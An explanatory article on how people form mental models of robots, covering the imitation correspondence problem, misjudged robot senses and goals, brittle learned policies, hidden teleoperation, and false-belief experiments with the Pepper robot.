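# How people misunderstand robots: mental models of robot perception and decision-making, and their effect on teaching and trust

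## What is the correspondence problem between people and robots?

In the study of imitation, the correspondence problem is the task of copying a behaviour with a body unlike the one that first performed it, as when a parrot reproduces a spoken word without human lips, or a robot with a two-fingered gripper tries to fold a towel the way a person does. People face a related difficulty in understanding robots. Anyone who teaches a robot, shares a kitchen with one or supervises several at work needs some idea of what it senses, how it chooses its next movement and what it has learned so far. Psychologists call this a mental model, which people use to explain what a thing has done and predict what it will do next. People tend to base their mental model of a robot on what they know about people and animals, but robots differ from both in ways that are often not visible.

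Researchers stated the imitator's difficulty first, and far more exactly than the human one.

### Copying with an unlike body

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, two computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the framework in 1998. Their paper *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* describes an imitator that observes a demonstrator start from some situation and pass through a series of subgoals. The imitator must then find and carry out actions with its own body that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal can be an action, a state, an effect or a mixture of these. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn deliberately leave open what counts as corresponding.

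For two similar bodies, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, give the mapping that would seem obvious to a human observer: left arm to left arm, right eye to right eye, tail to tail. Yet even between two people, more than one mapping is possible. If a teacher raises her left arm, a pupil facing her might raise the left arm too or, as in a mirror, the right. When the bodies are less similar, there are more mappings to choose from. Dolphins in Louis Herman's experiments copied a human's raised legs with their tails, a mapping that works well but doesn't follow from anatomy.

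In *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn simulated a simple case in which a model of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, imitates a person. Suppose the person kneels on the floor and pushes a ball half a metre to the left with one arm.

- To match the **state**, the dog puts a front leg into the posture in which the person's arm ended.
- To match the **action**, it swings the leg through the same change of angle as the arm, from wherever the leg happened to be.
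- To match the **effect**, it gets the ball half a metre to the left, with its nose if the leg is too short.

Copying a person's movement and copying its result can require different actions. A robot that exactly matches the arm's final posture with its leg may never touch the ball, but it could produce the same result by shoving the ball with its nose, without copying the movement at all.

The mathematics is short. Write a posture as a list $S$ of joint angles, and an action as the difference between two successive postures, $A = S' - S$. If demonstrator $\alpha$ and imitator $\beta$ have the same $n$ joint angles, the mismatch in state and the mismatch in action are

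$$\mu_{\text{state}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} |S_j^{\alpha} - S_j^{\beta}|, \qquad \mu_{\text{action}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} |A_j^{\alpha} - A_j^{\beta}|,$$

and the imitator copies well to the extent that it keeps one of these (or a weighted mix) small. A person's arm in the simulation has three segments and the dog's leg has two, so the angles do not line up. Alissandrakis and colleagues therefore put a table of weights between the bodies, a correspondence matrix $C$, whose entry $w_{i,j}$ fixes how strongly the demonstrator's $i$-th angle drives the imitator's $j$-th. Multiplying $S^{\alpha}$ by $C$ yields a target posture in the dog's own joints. One choice of weights sends arms to front legs. Another sends the left arm to the tail and the right arm to the neck and head, so that the person works the dog like a puppet. The researchers wrote these matrices by hand, which means that the simulation shows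 what a correspondence does once somebody has chosen it, and leaves open how a robot would find a good one.

A robot that matches effects does not have to copy the teacher's joint movements, but it must still choose which effects to match. A robot learning to lay a table might need to put the salad bowl at the centre (absolute position), put the fork beside the plate (relative position), or repeat the whole arrangement at the next seat (relative displacement). If every object starts where it started in the demonstration, these interpretations give the same result, so the robot can't tell from the demonstration which one the teacher meant. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues concentrated on effects because they assumed that people would care most about what a home robot does to objects. That assumption is plausible for a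 kitchen but would be a poor one for teaching dance, where the movements themselves matter.

Sometimes no choice of mapping gives a perfect copy. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied this with chess pieces, which they treated as creatures with different bodies on an otherwise empty board. If a queen moves three squares east, a rook can do the same, and a king can get there in three steps. A bishop can't reach the target square because it is the wrong colour, so the bishop ends up next to it. A knight also ends up next to it if it follows the researchers' simplest rule, which accepts only moves that shorten the distance to the target. The knight could reach the target in three moves (one square west and two north, then twice two squares east and one south) if it were allowed to move away from it at first. The two failures look alike from the outside,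 but a different search method would fix the knight's, while no learning can fix the bishop's because its body limits where it can go.

Robot engineers today mostly speak of an embodiment gap. *Demo-JEPA* (2026), which presents a method for copying from a single demonstration, uses the term for the physical mismatch between demonstrator and learner. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, use it slightly differently, for the gap between a model, representation or dataset that many robots share and its use on one particular robot. Their survey mainly covers vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In such a model, the goal "lift the cup" may transfer from one robot to another, but a hand with a different number of fingers needs a different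 grasp, and the same commanded displacement can produce different physical behaviour on two arms.

Recent work tends to favor matching by effect. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) ranks copying a human pose as the weakest form of transfer and argues that a robot should preserve the physical change that matters for the task. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026) applies a version of this idea by transferring the object's motion and discarding the hand's.

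### The person's half of the problem

All of this work takes the side of the imitator. The wider sense of "correspondence problem", the one that matters from here on, also takes in the person, who has to work out how an unlike machine perceives, decides and learns. The original theory already left room for an onlooker. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn hold that whether two behaviours match depends on who is judging, and they give a test that any proposed correspondence has to pass. Pair up the states of two agents, and pair up their sequences of actions. Agents that start in paired states and carry out paired actions must then finish in paired states. In symbols, with $\Phi$ for the pairs of states and $\Psi$ for the pairs of action sequences,

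$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \ \Rightarrow\ (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi,$$

where $xs$ stands for the state that results when the first agent carries out $s$ in state $x$.

Someone watching a robot makes similar matches between the robot and a person, usually without noticing. When the camera points at a cup, the observer assumes the robot is in the same situation as a person looking at the cup. When the arm moves forward, the observer assumes the robot is reaching for the cup as a person would. The observer therefore expects the same outcome, and if the arm knocks the cup over, at least one of the matches was wrong. The analogy with imitation is loose, because an observer only has to predict a behaviour, not produce it.

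Assuming that people and robots work in the same way helps little. Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021), in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, found that models of how people and robots communicate often give both the same components and processes. They argue for asymmetric models that specify the differences, partly because humanlike behaviour in a robot can lead people to expect too much of it. They would still draw on the psychology of human conversation, since it is a good guide to what people will expect from a robot, though a much worse guide to what the robot will do.

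Researchers who study the human side of this problem rarely call it the correspondence problem, and searching for that term mostly turns up work on imitation. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) call one part of it the perceptual belief problem, and their experiments suggest that people have trouble keeping track of what a robot with unfamiliar senses has noticed. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke define a robot's perceptual beliefs as what it knows or believes about objects and events based on its perception. Here, "knows" and "believes" are shorthand for what the sensors have registered and don't imply that the robot has a mind.

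Research on teaching uses another name, "mental model mismatch". In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) use it for the gap between how a person thinks a system works and how it really works, and they propose a score for it. They attribute the gap to people's habit of projecting their own experience onto the machine, whose learning algorithm may have little in common with human learning. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) still uses the term, and attributes such mismatches to teachers' intentions that do not fit the way the robot learns. Neither name quite covers the whole field, because the perceptual belief problem concerns the senses and the work on mismatch concentrates on teaching. A person can also be wrong about how a robot chooses between two things it has perceived correctly.

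### A table-clearing arm

In a hypothetical example, a family owns a robot arm, bolted to the edge of the dining table, that moves dishes into a tray after meals. The robot uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to each surface in view, to locate objects to grasp. The camera often returns no reading for clear glass.

The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but a modern robot usually learns most of it. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries things out and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or action was, and it need not involve any pleasure. The arm's maker might set it at plus one for each dish that reaches the tray and minus ten for each breakage.

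The owner can also teach the arm through learning from demonstration, in which a person performs the task or guides the arm through it by hand, and the robot derives a policy from those examples. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a person's behaviour to infer which reward they are pursuing. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes an instruction, such as "clear the plates first", as part of its input. Developers commonly train such a model on a large amount of data from other sources and then adapt it to a particular task. According to *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, this adaptation usually uses tens to a few hundred recorded attempts by one robot at one task.

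Suppose a robot arm collects the plates one evening and leaves a tumbler standing. Its camera didn't detect the glass, so its policy treats that part of the table as empty. Its owner thinks the arm saw the glass and knows to be careful with it, but the next evening it drags a serving dish through it. She also assumes the arm is trying to leave her with a clean table, but its training rewarded putting dishes in the tray, so it carries off a half-eaten dessert and leaves the crumbs. She believes her four demonstrations taught it to start once everyone has finished eating. However, she had stacked the plates before each demonstration, and the policy came to depend on the stack. When nobody stacks the plates one night, the arm stays still and she thinks it is broken. To fix the problem with the tumblers, she gives five more demonstrations with glasses on the table, but these don't help because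 the camera still can't detect the glasses.

She could predict what the arm will do around the tumblers without learning any optics. A model of the mechanism would explain how the arm's parts produce its behaviour: the camera relies on light that comes back from a surface, clear glass lets much of that light through, and the software leaves a blank where it receives too little. A model that is good enough for prediction can be much cruder. "It acts as if clear glasses weren't there" does not mention light, but from this she can work out that she should remove the tumblers before she switches the arm on. A correct prediction is enough for most of an owner's decisions about a robot, such as when to use it, what to keep out of its way and when to step in. Thellman and Ziemke tested this kind of prediction by recording where people expected a robot to point. Hardly anyone could meet a stricter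 standard, since even the engineers who train a large neural network can seldom trace a particular movement to its cause inside the network.

The cruder model can fail when conditions change. Suppose someone leaves a glass of milk on the table. Milk is opaque and reflects light, so the camera detects a solid white object and the arm reaches for it. The owner doesn't expect this because her rule about glasses has always worked before. A technician who knew why the camera misses clear glass could have predicted it, and anyone who has to repair the arm, replace its camera or certify it for other people's kitchens needs that kind of knowledge. The owner could manage by adding the exception to her rule, if she learns of it before the arm spills the milk.

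## Why do people misjudge how a robot decides and acts?

The owner of the table-clearing arm could work out her rule about glasses only after watching it go wrong. Most people start forming ideas about a robot before they have any such evidence. They guess what it knows and can do from its face (or lack of one), the way it talks and perhaps who made it.

### Appearance, voice and origin

A humanlike voice could change how someone treats a machine in at least two ways. It could trigger a social habit, which requires no theory of how the machine works, or it could change the person's mental model of the machine, which then changes their behaviour. *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005) compares these accounts and cites an earlier experiment that seems to favour the second. Participants played for real money in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player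 gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. They cooperated with a computer character that looked like a person as often as with a real person, but much less often with one that looked like a dog, unless they owned a dog. Lee and colleagues infer that dog owners had a mental model of dogs as cooperative. However, a habit of being nice to dogs would produce the same result, so the experiment does little to show which account is right.

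Their own two experiments tested what people think a robot knows. Students at the University of Hong Kong watched a video of a humanoid robot called Pearl talking with an experimenter. Half heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half heard it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. The researchers told both groups that the robot understood English, Cantonese and sixteen other languages. The students then looked at photographs of fourteen landmarks and estimated the chance that the robot could identify each one. Some landmarks were famous everywhere, such as the Statue of Liberty, some were known mainly in one of the two cities, and some were obscure in both.

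| Landmarks familiar to | Experiment 1, New York robot | Experiment 1, Hong Kong robot | Experiment 2, New York robot | Experiment 2, Hong Kong robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| People in Hong Kong only | 64% | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| People in New York only | 58% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| People in neither city | 34% | 48% | 49% | 56% |

The landmarks' fame had the largest effect on the estimates. The students expected the robot to recognise the same landmarks as people do, whether it came from Hong Kong or New York. Lee and colleagues compared the estimates with those that Hong Kong students had made about real people in an earlier study. The two sets were correlated across the landmarks (0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one), but the estimates were higher overall for the robot.

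The students' estimates also varied with the robot's origin. They gave the American robot lower estimates than the other robot for Hong Kong landmarks and for obscure ones, but gave both nearly the same estimates for landmarks known mainly in New York, the American robot's home city. The experiments can't separate the effect of the robot's stated origin from that of the language it spoke, because the two always changed together. Judging by the published statistics, the first analysis covered about 30 of the 60 students who took part, and the second about 43 of 48. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

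We don't know how the students thought the robot had learned about the city. They might have imagined that engineers loaded a database of local sights, that the robot had been around town, or that it picked up place names along with the language. Lee and colleagues suspect that people can be quite sure a robot "knows all about New York" with only weak ideas about how it could have learned this. Any of these explanations could be true of some robot, but none follows from the language it speaks in a video.

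A robot's proportions can have a similar effect. In *The advisor robot*, Powers and Kiesler (2006) varied the voice pitch and head dimensions of a humanoid that gave people health advice. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third, and found evidence that the voice and head affected people's mental model of the robot, which in turn affected their willingness to follow its advice. The evidence for the first step is stronger than for the second, because an experimenter can assign a voice at random but can only measure the mental model that results. Something else about the participants could influence both their model and their willingness.

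People can form a mental model of a machine from a description alone. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people short written accounts of an AI system that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the system sentient led people to see more of a mind in it than calling it autonomous did, while calling it autonomous made them feel more threatened. They also inferred autonomy from sentience more strongly than sentience from autonomy. The accounts described AI in general, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a robot present. But they suggest that advertising can supply much of a buyer's mental model of a robot before it is unpacked.

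### Speech as evidence of skill

A robot's speech can affect how physically capable people think it is. For *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) made eight videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while a man washed dishes beside it. The robot dropped the meal in half of the videos. In each video, it either kept quiet, gave a warning ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted about a basketball game, or both warned and chatted. After exclusions, 186 people in the United States each watched two of the videos online and rated how capable each robot was of fourteen physical jobs, from wiping surfaces to child care, on a scale from 1 to 7.

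The robots that spoke scored 4.74 on average for physical ability, and the silent ones 4.35. The difference is modest, but the arm was the same. Task performance rightly made a bigger difference, with robots scoring 5.30 when they succeeded and 4.04 when they failed.

Chat and warnings had different effects. When the robot succeeded, viewers gave the chatty version 5.59 and the version that issued warnings 5.18. When it dropped the meal, the chatty robot came out slightly lower, at 3.93 against 4.14. Cha and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and noticed it in the averages, so it needs a repeat before anyone leans on it. Viewers' comments make it plausible, however. Some found it odd that a robot able to make small talk about basketball could drop a meal and then neither mention it nor recover, while others remarked that the warnings had revealed the robot's limitations. A robot that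 only announces that it is about to reverse sounds like a delivery van, and people have sensible expectations of delivery vans. (Several viewers also found the warnings tiresome.)

A real improvement can leave people's estimates of a robot's ability almost unchanged. In a smaller study, Cha and colleagues showed people the same robot taking 2.3 minutes over the job and then half that time. A robotics engineer of the day would have considered this an enormous advance, beyond what robots could do, but ratings of physical ability rose only from 3.66 to 4.00. Only fourteen people remained after exclusions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Their comments showed that they had noticed the extra speed, but some thought the robot was still too slow, and others saw no reason why a faster robot should be better at other tasks.

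In 2015 a robot's conversation came from a script. A developer can now connect a robot to a large language model and get fluent conversation on almost any subject, without improving the robot's grip. If people still infer manual skill from conversation, they will overestimate such a robot by more than Cha's viewers did. But years of talking to chatbots, which have no hands, may have weakened that inference. Finding out which is true would require an experiment with a current robot.

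### Explaining a robot by its reasons

Once a robot moves, people usually make sense of what it does by asking what it wants and believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance predict from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Those taking the design stance assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how they can predict that an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Those taking the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

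None of this requires the robot to have a mind. Suppose two people watch the table-clearing arm and both say that it wants the plates in the tray, one literally and the other as a figure of speech. Both will predict that the next plate goes in the tray. That is why an engineer who is certain that robots have no desires can still say "it wants to turn left" without being misled.

People use much more of this vocabulary than "wants" and "thinks". Psychologists distinguish several ways of explaining an action, and all of them fit the arm that carried off a half-eaten dessert:

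- A **reason** is a belief or desire in the light of which the agent acted: it thought that everyone had finished.
- A **cause** produces behaviour that nobody intended: a motor slipped.
- A **causal history** explains where the reasons came from: its maker trained it on restaurant tables.
- An **enabling factor** explains how the action could succeed: the bowl was light enough to lift.

When someone explains a person's behavior, listeners expect reasons for things done on purpose and mere causes for accidents. De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's explanations of robot behavior subtly reveal mental state inferences*, asked whether people explain robot behavior the same way. Thellman and de Graaf summarize the result in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, writing that people spontaneously explain what robots do with the same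 kinds of explanation they use for one another.

Some people go further and credit a robot with thoughts about other people's thoughts. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 participants watched a man try to fool Pepper, a humanoid robot. He distracted it and, while it looked away, moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent of the participants explained what the robot did next by saying it believed the man was deceiving it. Most robots have no mechanism for forming such a belief. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task, though people who readily see social insight in a machine may differ from others in ways that also affect how they bargain.

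There is still a good case for the shortcut. People don't have to learn it, because everyone has practised it since childhood, and it works without any access to the software. Engineers build robots to achieve goals, so a well-built robot will mostly do what an agent with that goal would do. A hotel guest who sees a delivery robot waiting at a closed lift and thinks "it wants to go up" knows enough to press the button. To use the design stance, the guest would need a manual, and the physical stance would take more information than anyone has. The evidence for this case is thinner than one might expect, because researchers have studied at length whether people take the intentional stance towards robots but have seldom measured how often the resulting predictions come true.

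Frijns and colleagues discuss the philosopher Johanna Seibt's objection that intentional words are confusing and inaccurate when applied to robots, and her proposal to say instead that a robot imitates, mimics or approximates an activity such as communicating. They keep the ordinary word because it is practical and because they are concerned with how a robot appears to the person in front of it. When people predict a robot's behaviour, the word "wants" causes less trouble than the wrong goal they attach to it. The owner of the arm was right to treat it as pursuing a goal, but she assumed a person's goal, a clean table, when the arm's goal was dishes in the tray. Someone who assumed the right goal would have predicted the loss of the dessert.

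### Expecting a skill to carry over

People who correctly identify an agent's goal may still assume that it will pursue that goal sensibly in any setting. When the agent is a person, this assumption is safe for everyday skills. Someone who can take a meal out of a microwave can almost certainly wipe down the counter, and can do both in a kitchen they have never seen, because they use the same eyes, hands and general understanding each time.

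The ratings in Cha's experiment depend on this kind of inference. Viewers watched a robot attempt one job and then rated it on fourteen. A single success put the average across the fourteen well above the middle of the scale, and a single dropped meal lowered it by more than a point. Cha and colleagues report only the average, so we cannot tell whether any viewer would have trusted the robot with a child. But viewers did treat one performance as evidence of general ability, since they had nothing else to go on. The researchers used videos partly because the real robot did not perform the task reliably, so the successful video overstated the robot's ability even at the one job viewers had seen.

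A learned policy can lack the general ability that would justify the inference. Developers often train one by imitation. In a simplified version, the training data consist of camera images $o_i$, instructions $\ell_i$ and the movements $a_i$ that a demonstrator made in response, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the total error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(o_i, \ell_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

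as small as possible. Only recorded situations appear in the sum. Two policies can have the same small error on all of them and behave quite differently once somebody moves the camera, because nothing in the training told them apart. A person who learns to pick up a cup learns something about cups. The policy may have learned that, or it may have learned which movement goes with which arrangement of pixels, and an onlooker can't see the difference for as long as the arrangement stays the same.

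Instructions have the same problem, and it is especially easy to miss. Suppose that in every recording with plates on the table the instruction was "clear the plates", and in every recording with cups it was "clear the cups". The instruction is then a function of the image, $\ell_i = g(o_i)$. Define a second policy $\pi'(o) = \pi(o, g(o))$, which takes no instruction. It makes the same movements as the first in every recorded situation, so it has the same training error. Training therefore does not favor a policy that uses the instruction over one that ignores it. When the owner says "clear the plates" and the arm clears them, she concludes that it understood her, but it might have done the same if she had said something unrelated. She would find out only by putting plates and cups on the table together and asking for one of them.

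Two sets of tests from 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO*, tested vision-language-action models for these weaknesses. Both build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks on which leading models had reached very high success rates, in scenes that closely resembled their training data. *LIBERO-Plus* changed conditions such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* changed the objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. Success rates fell sharply in both. In *LIBERO-Plus*, they fell especially far when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed. Rewording the instruction had much less effect because the models tended to ignore it, much as $\pi'$ does.

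A person would hardly notice most of these changes. Someone who can put a bowl on a plate can still do it after taking a step to the left. An owner who has watched a robot succeed twenty times in one kitchen, and who judges it by human standards, therefore has no reason to worry about a lamp or a new tablecloth. The results come from simulation and from 2025 models, and a newer robot trained on more varied data may cope with every change on the list. The owner would still need to know which changes the training had covered, and she can't learn that from watching the robot succeed twenty times under the same lamp.

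This kind of failure is also hard to explain within the intentional stance. When a person does something foolish, an observer looks for a false belief or an odd desire to explain it. If a robot arm closes its gripper on empty air ten centimetres beside the cup, the observer may decide that it thinks the cup is over there. Sometimes that is a fair description. But if someone has knocked the camera, the policy may be producing the movement that used to go with a similar image, and there may be no single belief about the cup that predicts both this movement and the next. The design stance works better here, because the owner can work out what to fix from even a crude account of the robot's history, such as "It learned this with the camera higher up."

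### Who is deciding?

All of this assumes that the robot's own policy chooses its movements, but in some home robots a person in another building may be choosing them. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, the company said its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Researchers have long done something similar in Wizard of Oz studies, where a hidden experimenter controls the robot while the participant believes it acts by itself.

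Frijns and colleagues suggest that a person who deals with a partly autonomous robot could be said to communicate with a changing system that includes the robot's designers, developers and maintainers, with the robot's body as the place where the exchange happens. They also compare the way people see a robot to the way they see a partly hidden object as whole. The observer sees a moving body and assumes a single agent behind it. When a robot has a remote operator, the operator and the software may take turns deciding, or they may share a single movement if the operator chooses the object and the software closes the fingers. The body looks the same throughout.

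The mistake about generalisation is harder to detect when a human sometimes operates the robot. During those periods, an observer who expects humanlike common sense is largely right, because the operator supplies it. The robot will step around the cat and leave the unfinished dessert alone. The observer takes these successes as evidence about the robot itself, and is misled as soon as the policy takes over again.

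The error could be large. Suppose a household robot attempts 100 chores in a month. Its policy handles the 60 it has learned well and succeeds at 57. Operators handle the other 40 and succeed at 38. The family sees 95 successes in 100 and reasonably expects about the same next month. If the company then withdraws the operators, and the policy manages only 4 of the 40 chores they used to do, the success rate drops to 61 in 100. Averaging over more months would not have helped the family, because the operators always took the chores that would have exposed the policy's limits.

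An owner who books a remote session knows who is controlling the robot, but a guest in the house or someone watching a clip online doesn't. A light on the robot that showed when a person was driving it would help the guest and the viewer more than a description of how the policy works, at least when only the person or the software is in control at any given time. Shared control is harder to signal because, in a single grasp, a person may choose the target while software moves the fingers.

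## Can people tell what a robot sees, hears and knows?

Even if the owner of the table-clearing arm knows that nobody is driving it remotely, to predict its next movement she still has to judge what its sensors have registered, such as whether it detected the tumbler or heard her say "wait". This is the perceptual belief problem, which Thellman and Ziemke consider serious because so much else depends on it. Someone who believes that a delivery robot has detected her will keep walking and expect it to go round her. A robot's explanation that it stopped "because of the box" helps only a listener who can tell which box it detected.

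People rarely have this trouble with one another because their senses are so similar. A guest who can see the salt can assume that the person beside him sees it too. Robots' senses differ from model to model, and it is hard to tell from the outside what they are. Two floor-cleaning robots may look almost identical even though one navigates with a camera and the other with a laser. A robot with a thermal camera can detect a warm body in the dark, which no person can do, and still miss a glass door.

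### Eyes with a narrow view

When a robot has a face with eyes, people tend to assume human sight behind them. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, give the horizontal field of view of a person as more than 180 degrees. For Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, the figure is 54.4 degrees. A camera with a field of view $\theta$ covers a strip of width

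$$w = 2d\,\tan(\theta/2)$$

at distance $d$, which for Pepper comes to about $1.03\,d$. Looking straight ahead at something one metre away, it covers a strip about a metre wide. The tables in Wang's laboratory were 1.82 metres long, so Pepper would have to stand almost 1.8 metres back to get a whole one into view. Its vertical view is narrower still, at 44.6 degrees against a person's 160, and a worker who asks it for something from a tall set of shelves may be pointing at a shelf it can't see.

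Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study from their group in which participants misjudged what a robot could see. The robot was tidying the middle of a table while a person sat at the right-hand end watching a video. The person had left a cup at the left-hand end and asked, "Can you pass the cup?" The cup was outside the camera's view and the robot had not had a chance to look around, but participants assumed it could see the cup and wanted to know why it didn't hand it over. The robot could have turned its head to search, but if it had looked right first, that would also have puzzled a person who thought the cup was in plain view.

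### A ball behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke borrowed a method from child psychology, the false-belief task, to find out what people assume about a robot's senses. In this task, one person hides an object and another moves it, with or without the first person noticing. An onlooker who keeps track of what the first person knows can predict where that person will look for it. Psychologists have used a version with two-year-olds that requires no questions, because people often glance at where they expect something to happen just before it does.

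In the 2020 experiments, 155 adults watched videos of Pepper while a camera tracked their eyes. Two baskets stood in front of the robot, with a ball in one of them. An experimenter asked where the ball was, and Pepper pointed to the basket with the arm on that side. In the test, the experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot, silently moved the ball from the left basket to the right one, and asked again. A glance at the left arm meant the viewer expected Pepper to point to the old location because it had not seen the move, while a glance at the right arm meant the viewer thought it had. Before the curtain was drawn, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm, so viewers expected the robot to see the ball and answer correctly.

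In Thellman and Ziemke's study, 30 people saw a blackout curtain and another 30 saw a clear shower curtain. Of the 13 in the blackout group who glanced at either arm in time, 11 looked left, as if they assumed the curtain blocked the robot's view. With the clear curtain, four out of ten glances went left. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume a robot has human senses, and would therefore mispredict the behavior of one that could see through cloth.

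The blackout result fits that conclusion but could also be explained without it. An ordinary camera can't see through a blackout curtain either, so someone who thought of Pepper as a camera on wheels would have looked at the same arm. The clear curtain result fits less well. If viewers had assumed the robot could see whatever they could, nearly all of them should have expected it to see through transparent plastic, but only six of the ten did. Perhaps the others doubted that a machine could. Ten glances are too few to tell, and Thellman and Ziemke calculated that they would have needed at least 30 to detect a small or medium-sized tendency.

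The samples shrank because the researchers could count only people who made an anticipatory glance, on average 38% in any one test trial. Nobody knows what the rest expected, and they may have been the ones who were unsure. The Pepper in the videos also had no working vision. This isn't a problem for a study of what people expect, but it means a "correct" prediction in these experiments is one that matches the senses the researchers had assigned to the robot.

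### Baskets that make a noise

Another 30 people saw the blackout curtain, this time with containers that made distinctive sounds when someone opened them, dropped the ball in or closed the lid. A person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone, but they would have had to hear each sound, connect it with a container seen earlier and realise that it was relevant to the question.

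All eight people who glanced in time looked at the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that these viewers thought the robot could follow the ball by sound, and they treat this as evidence that people's humanlike assumptions are strong. However, their paper contradicts itself. The design section says a glance at the left arm would mean the viewer thought the robot had not heard the ball move, but the results count eight glances at the left arm and infer that viewers thought it had. The conclusion holds if "left" is a slip in the results, but otherwise the experiment shows that none of the eight expected Pepper to follow the sounds. The finding shouldn't be used as evidence until someone settles which it is.

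When the owner's robot arm drags a serving dish into a tumbler, the glass scrapes and rings, and anyone in the room would know what was happening. The arm has a microphone because it takes spoken instructions, so she may well assume that it heard the glass. But its software might use sound only to detect words.

### Learning by watching, and being told

People can correct a wrong idea about a robot's senses if they see the robot act on what it senses. Thellman and Ziemke had the people who had watched the two kinds of curtain watch five more trials, with the ball changing baskets each time. The robot now pointed to the right place from behind the blackout curtain and to the wrong place from behind the clear one, which few would have expected.

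| Trial | Glances counted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

People's first predictions repeated the result of the first experiment, but most were wrong because this robot's senses defied expectation. Two of the 13 people with the blackout curtain and four of the ten with the clear one happened to be right. Most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. Accuracy hardly changed after that, and more than a quarter of the predictions in the last trial were still wrong. Thellman and Ziemke found a clear upward trend (p = .003), but their statistical test treats each glance as if it came from a different person, although the same people watched all five trials.

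Viewers could have improved without thinking about what the robot could see. The rule "it always picks the basket with the ball" is enough for the blackout curtain, and "it always picks the empty one" is enough for the clear curtain. Such a rule may be enough for someone who only needs to predict the robot, but it wouldn't tell them what the robot would do if the experimenter hid the ball in a drawer. Someone who had decided that Pepper could see through cloth might at least wonder whether it could also see through wood.

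The owner of the arm has a harder time telling what it can see. In the experiment, the robot answered a direct question about what it knew every few seconds. The owner can find out that the arm has failed to see a tumbler only when it comes close enough to hit one, and on most evenings it clears the table without going near the glasses. Each uneventful evening looks to her like evidence that it can see them.

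In their last experiment, Thellman and Ziemke tested whether telling people what a robot can see improves their predictions. They showed 32 people a written message before each of three trials, for instance that the robot they were about to see "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". Another 33 people got no message. With the messages, 24 of 38 predictions were correct (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) without them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .106), and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that such information may be of limited value.

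That reading is more pessimistic than the data justify. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of no message to 41 points in favour of the message, which is compatible with a useless label and with an extremely useful one. In the blackout curtain trial, where the message contradicted what most people would have assumed, it improved predictions by 42 points (p = .020). However, this is one of three such comparisons, and it would narrowly miss significance after the usual correction. A label on the arm that says "does not detect clear glass" costs almost nothing, and these results give no reason to leave it off.

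All of this evidence comes from videos of one humanoid robot, shown to people whose average age was about 25. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to apply more widely, because decades of false-belief research with children have found little difference between using a doll, a drawing or a real person as the character. But children can take it for granted that a doll character sees as people do, and people can't assume this about a robot. If the robot were an arm without a face, people might assume less about what it perceives, or have no idea.

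### What a robot thinks you think

The beliefs discussed so far are first-order beliefs, which are about things, such as where a ball is. A second-order belief is about somebody's mind, for example that the man moving the ball is trying to trick you. According to Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), researchers had paid little attention to whether people think robots have second-order beliefs. In the deception experiment with Pepper and the two cups, about one participant in five thought the robot had such a belief.

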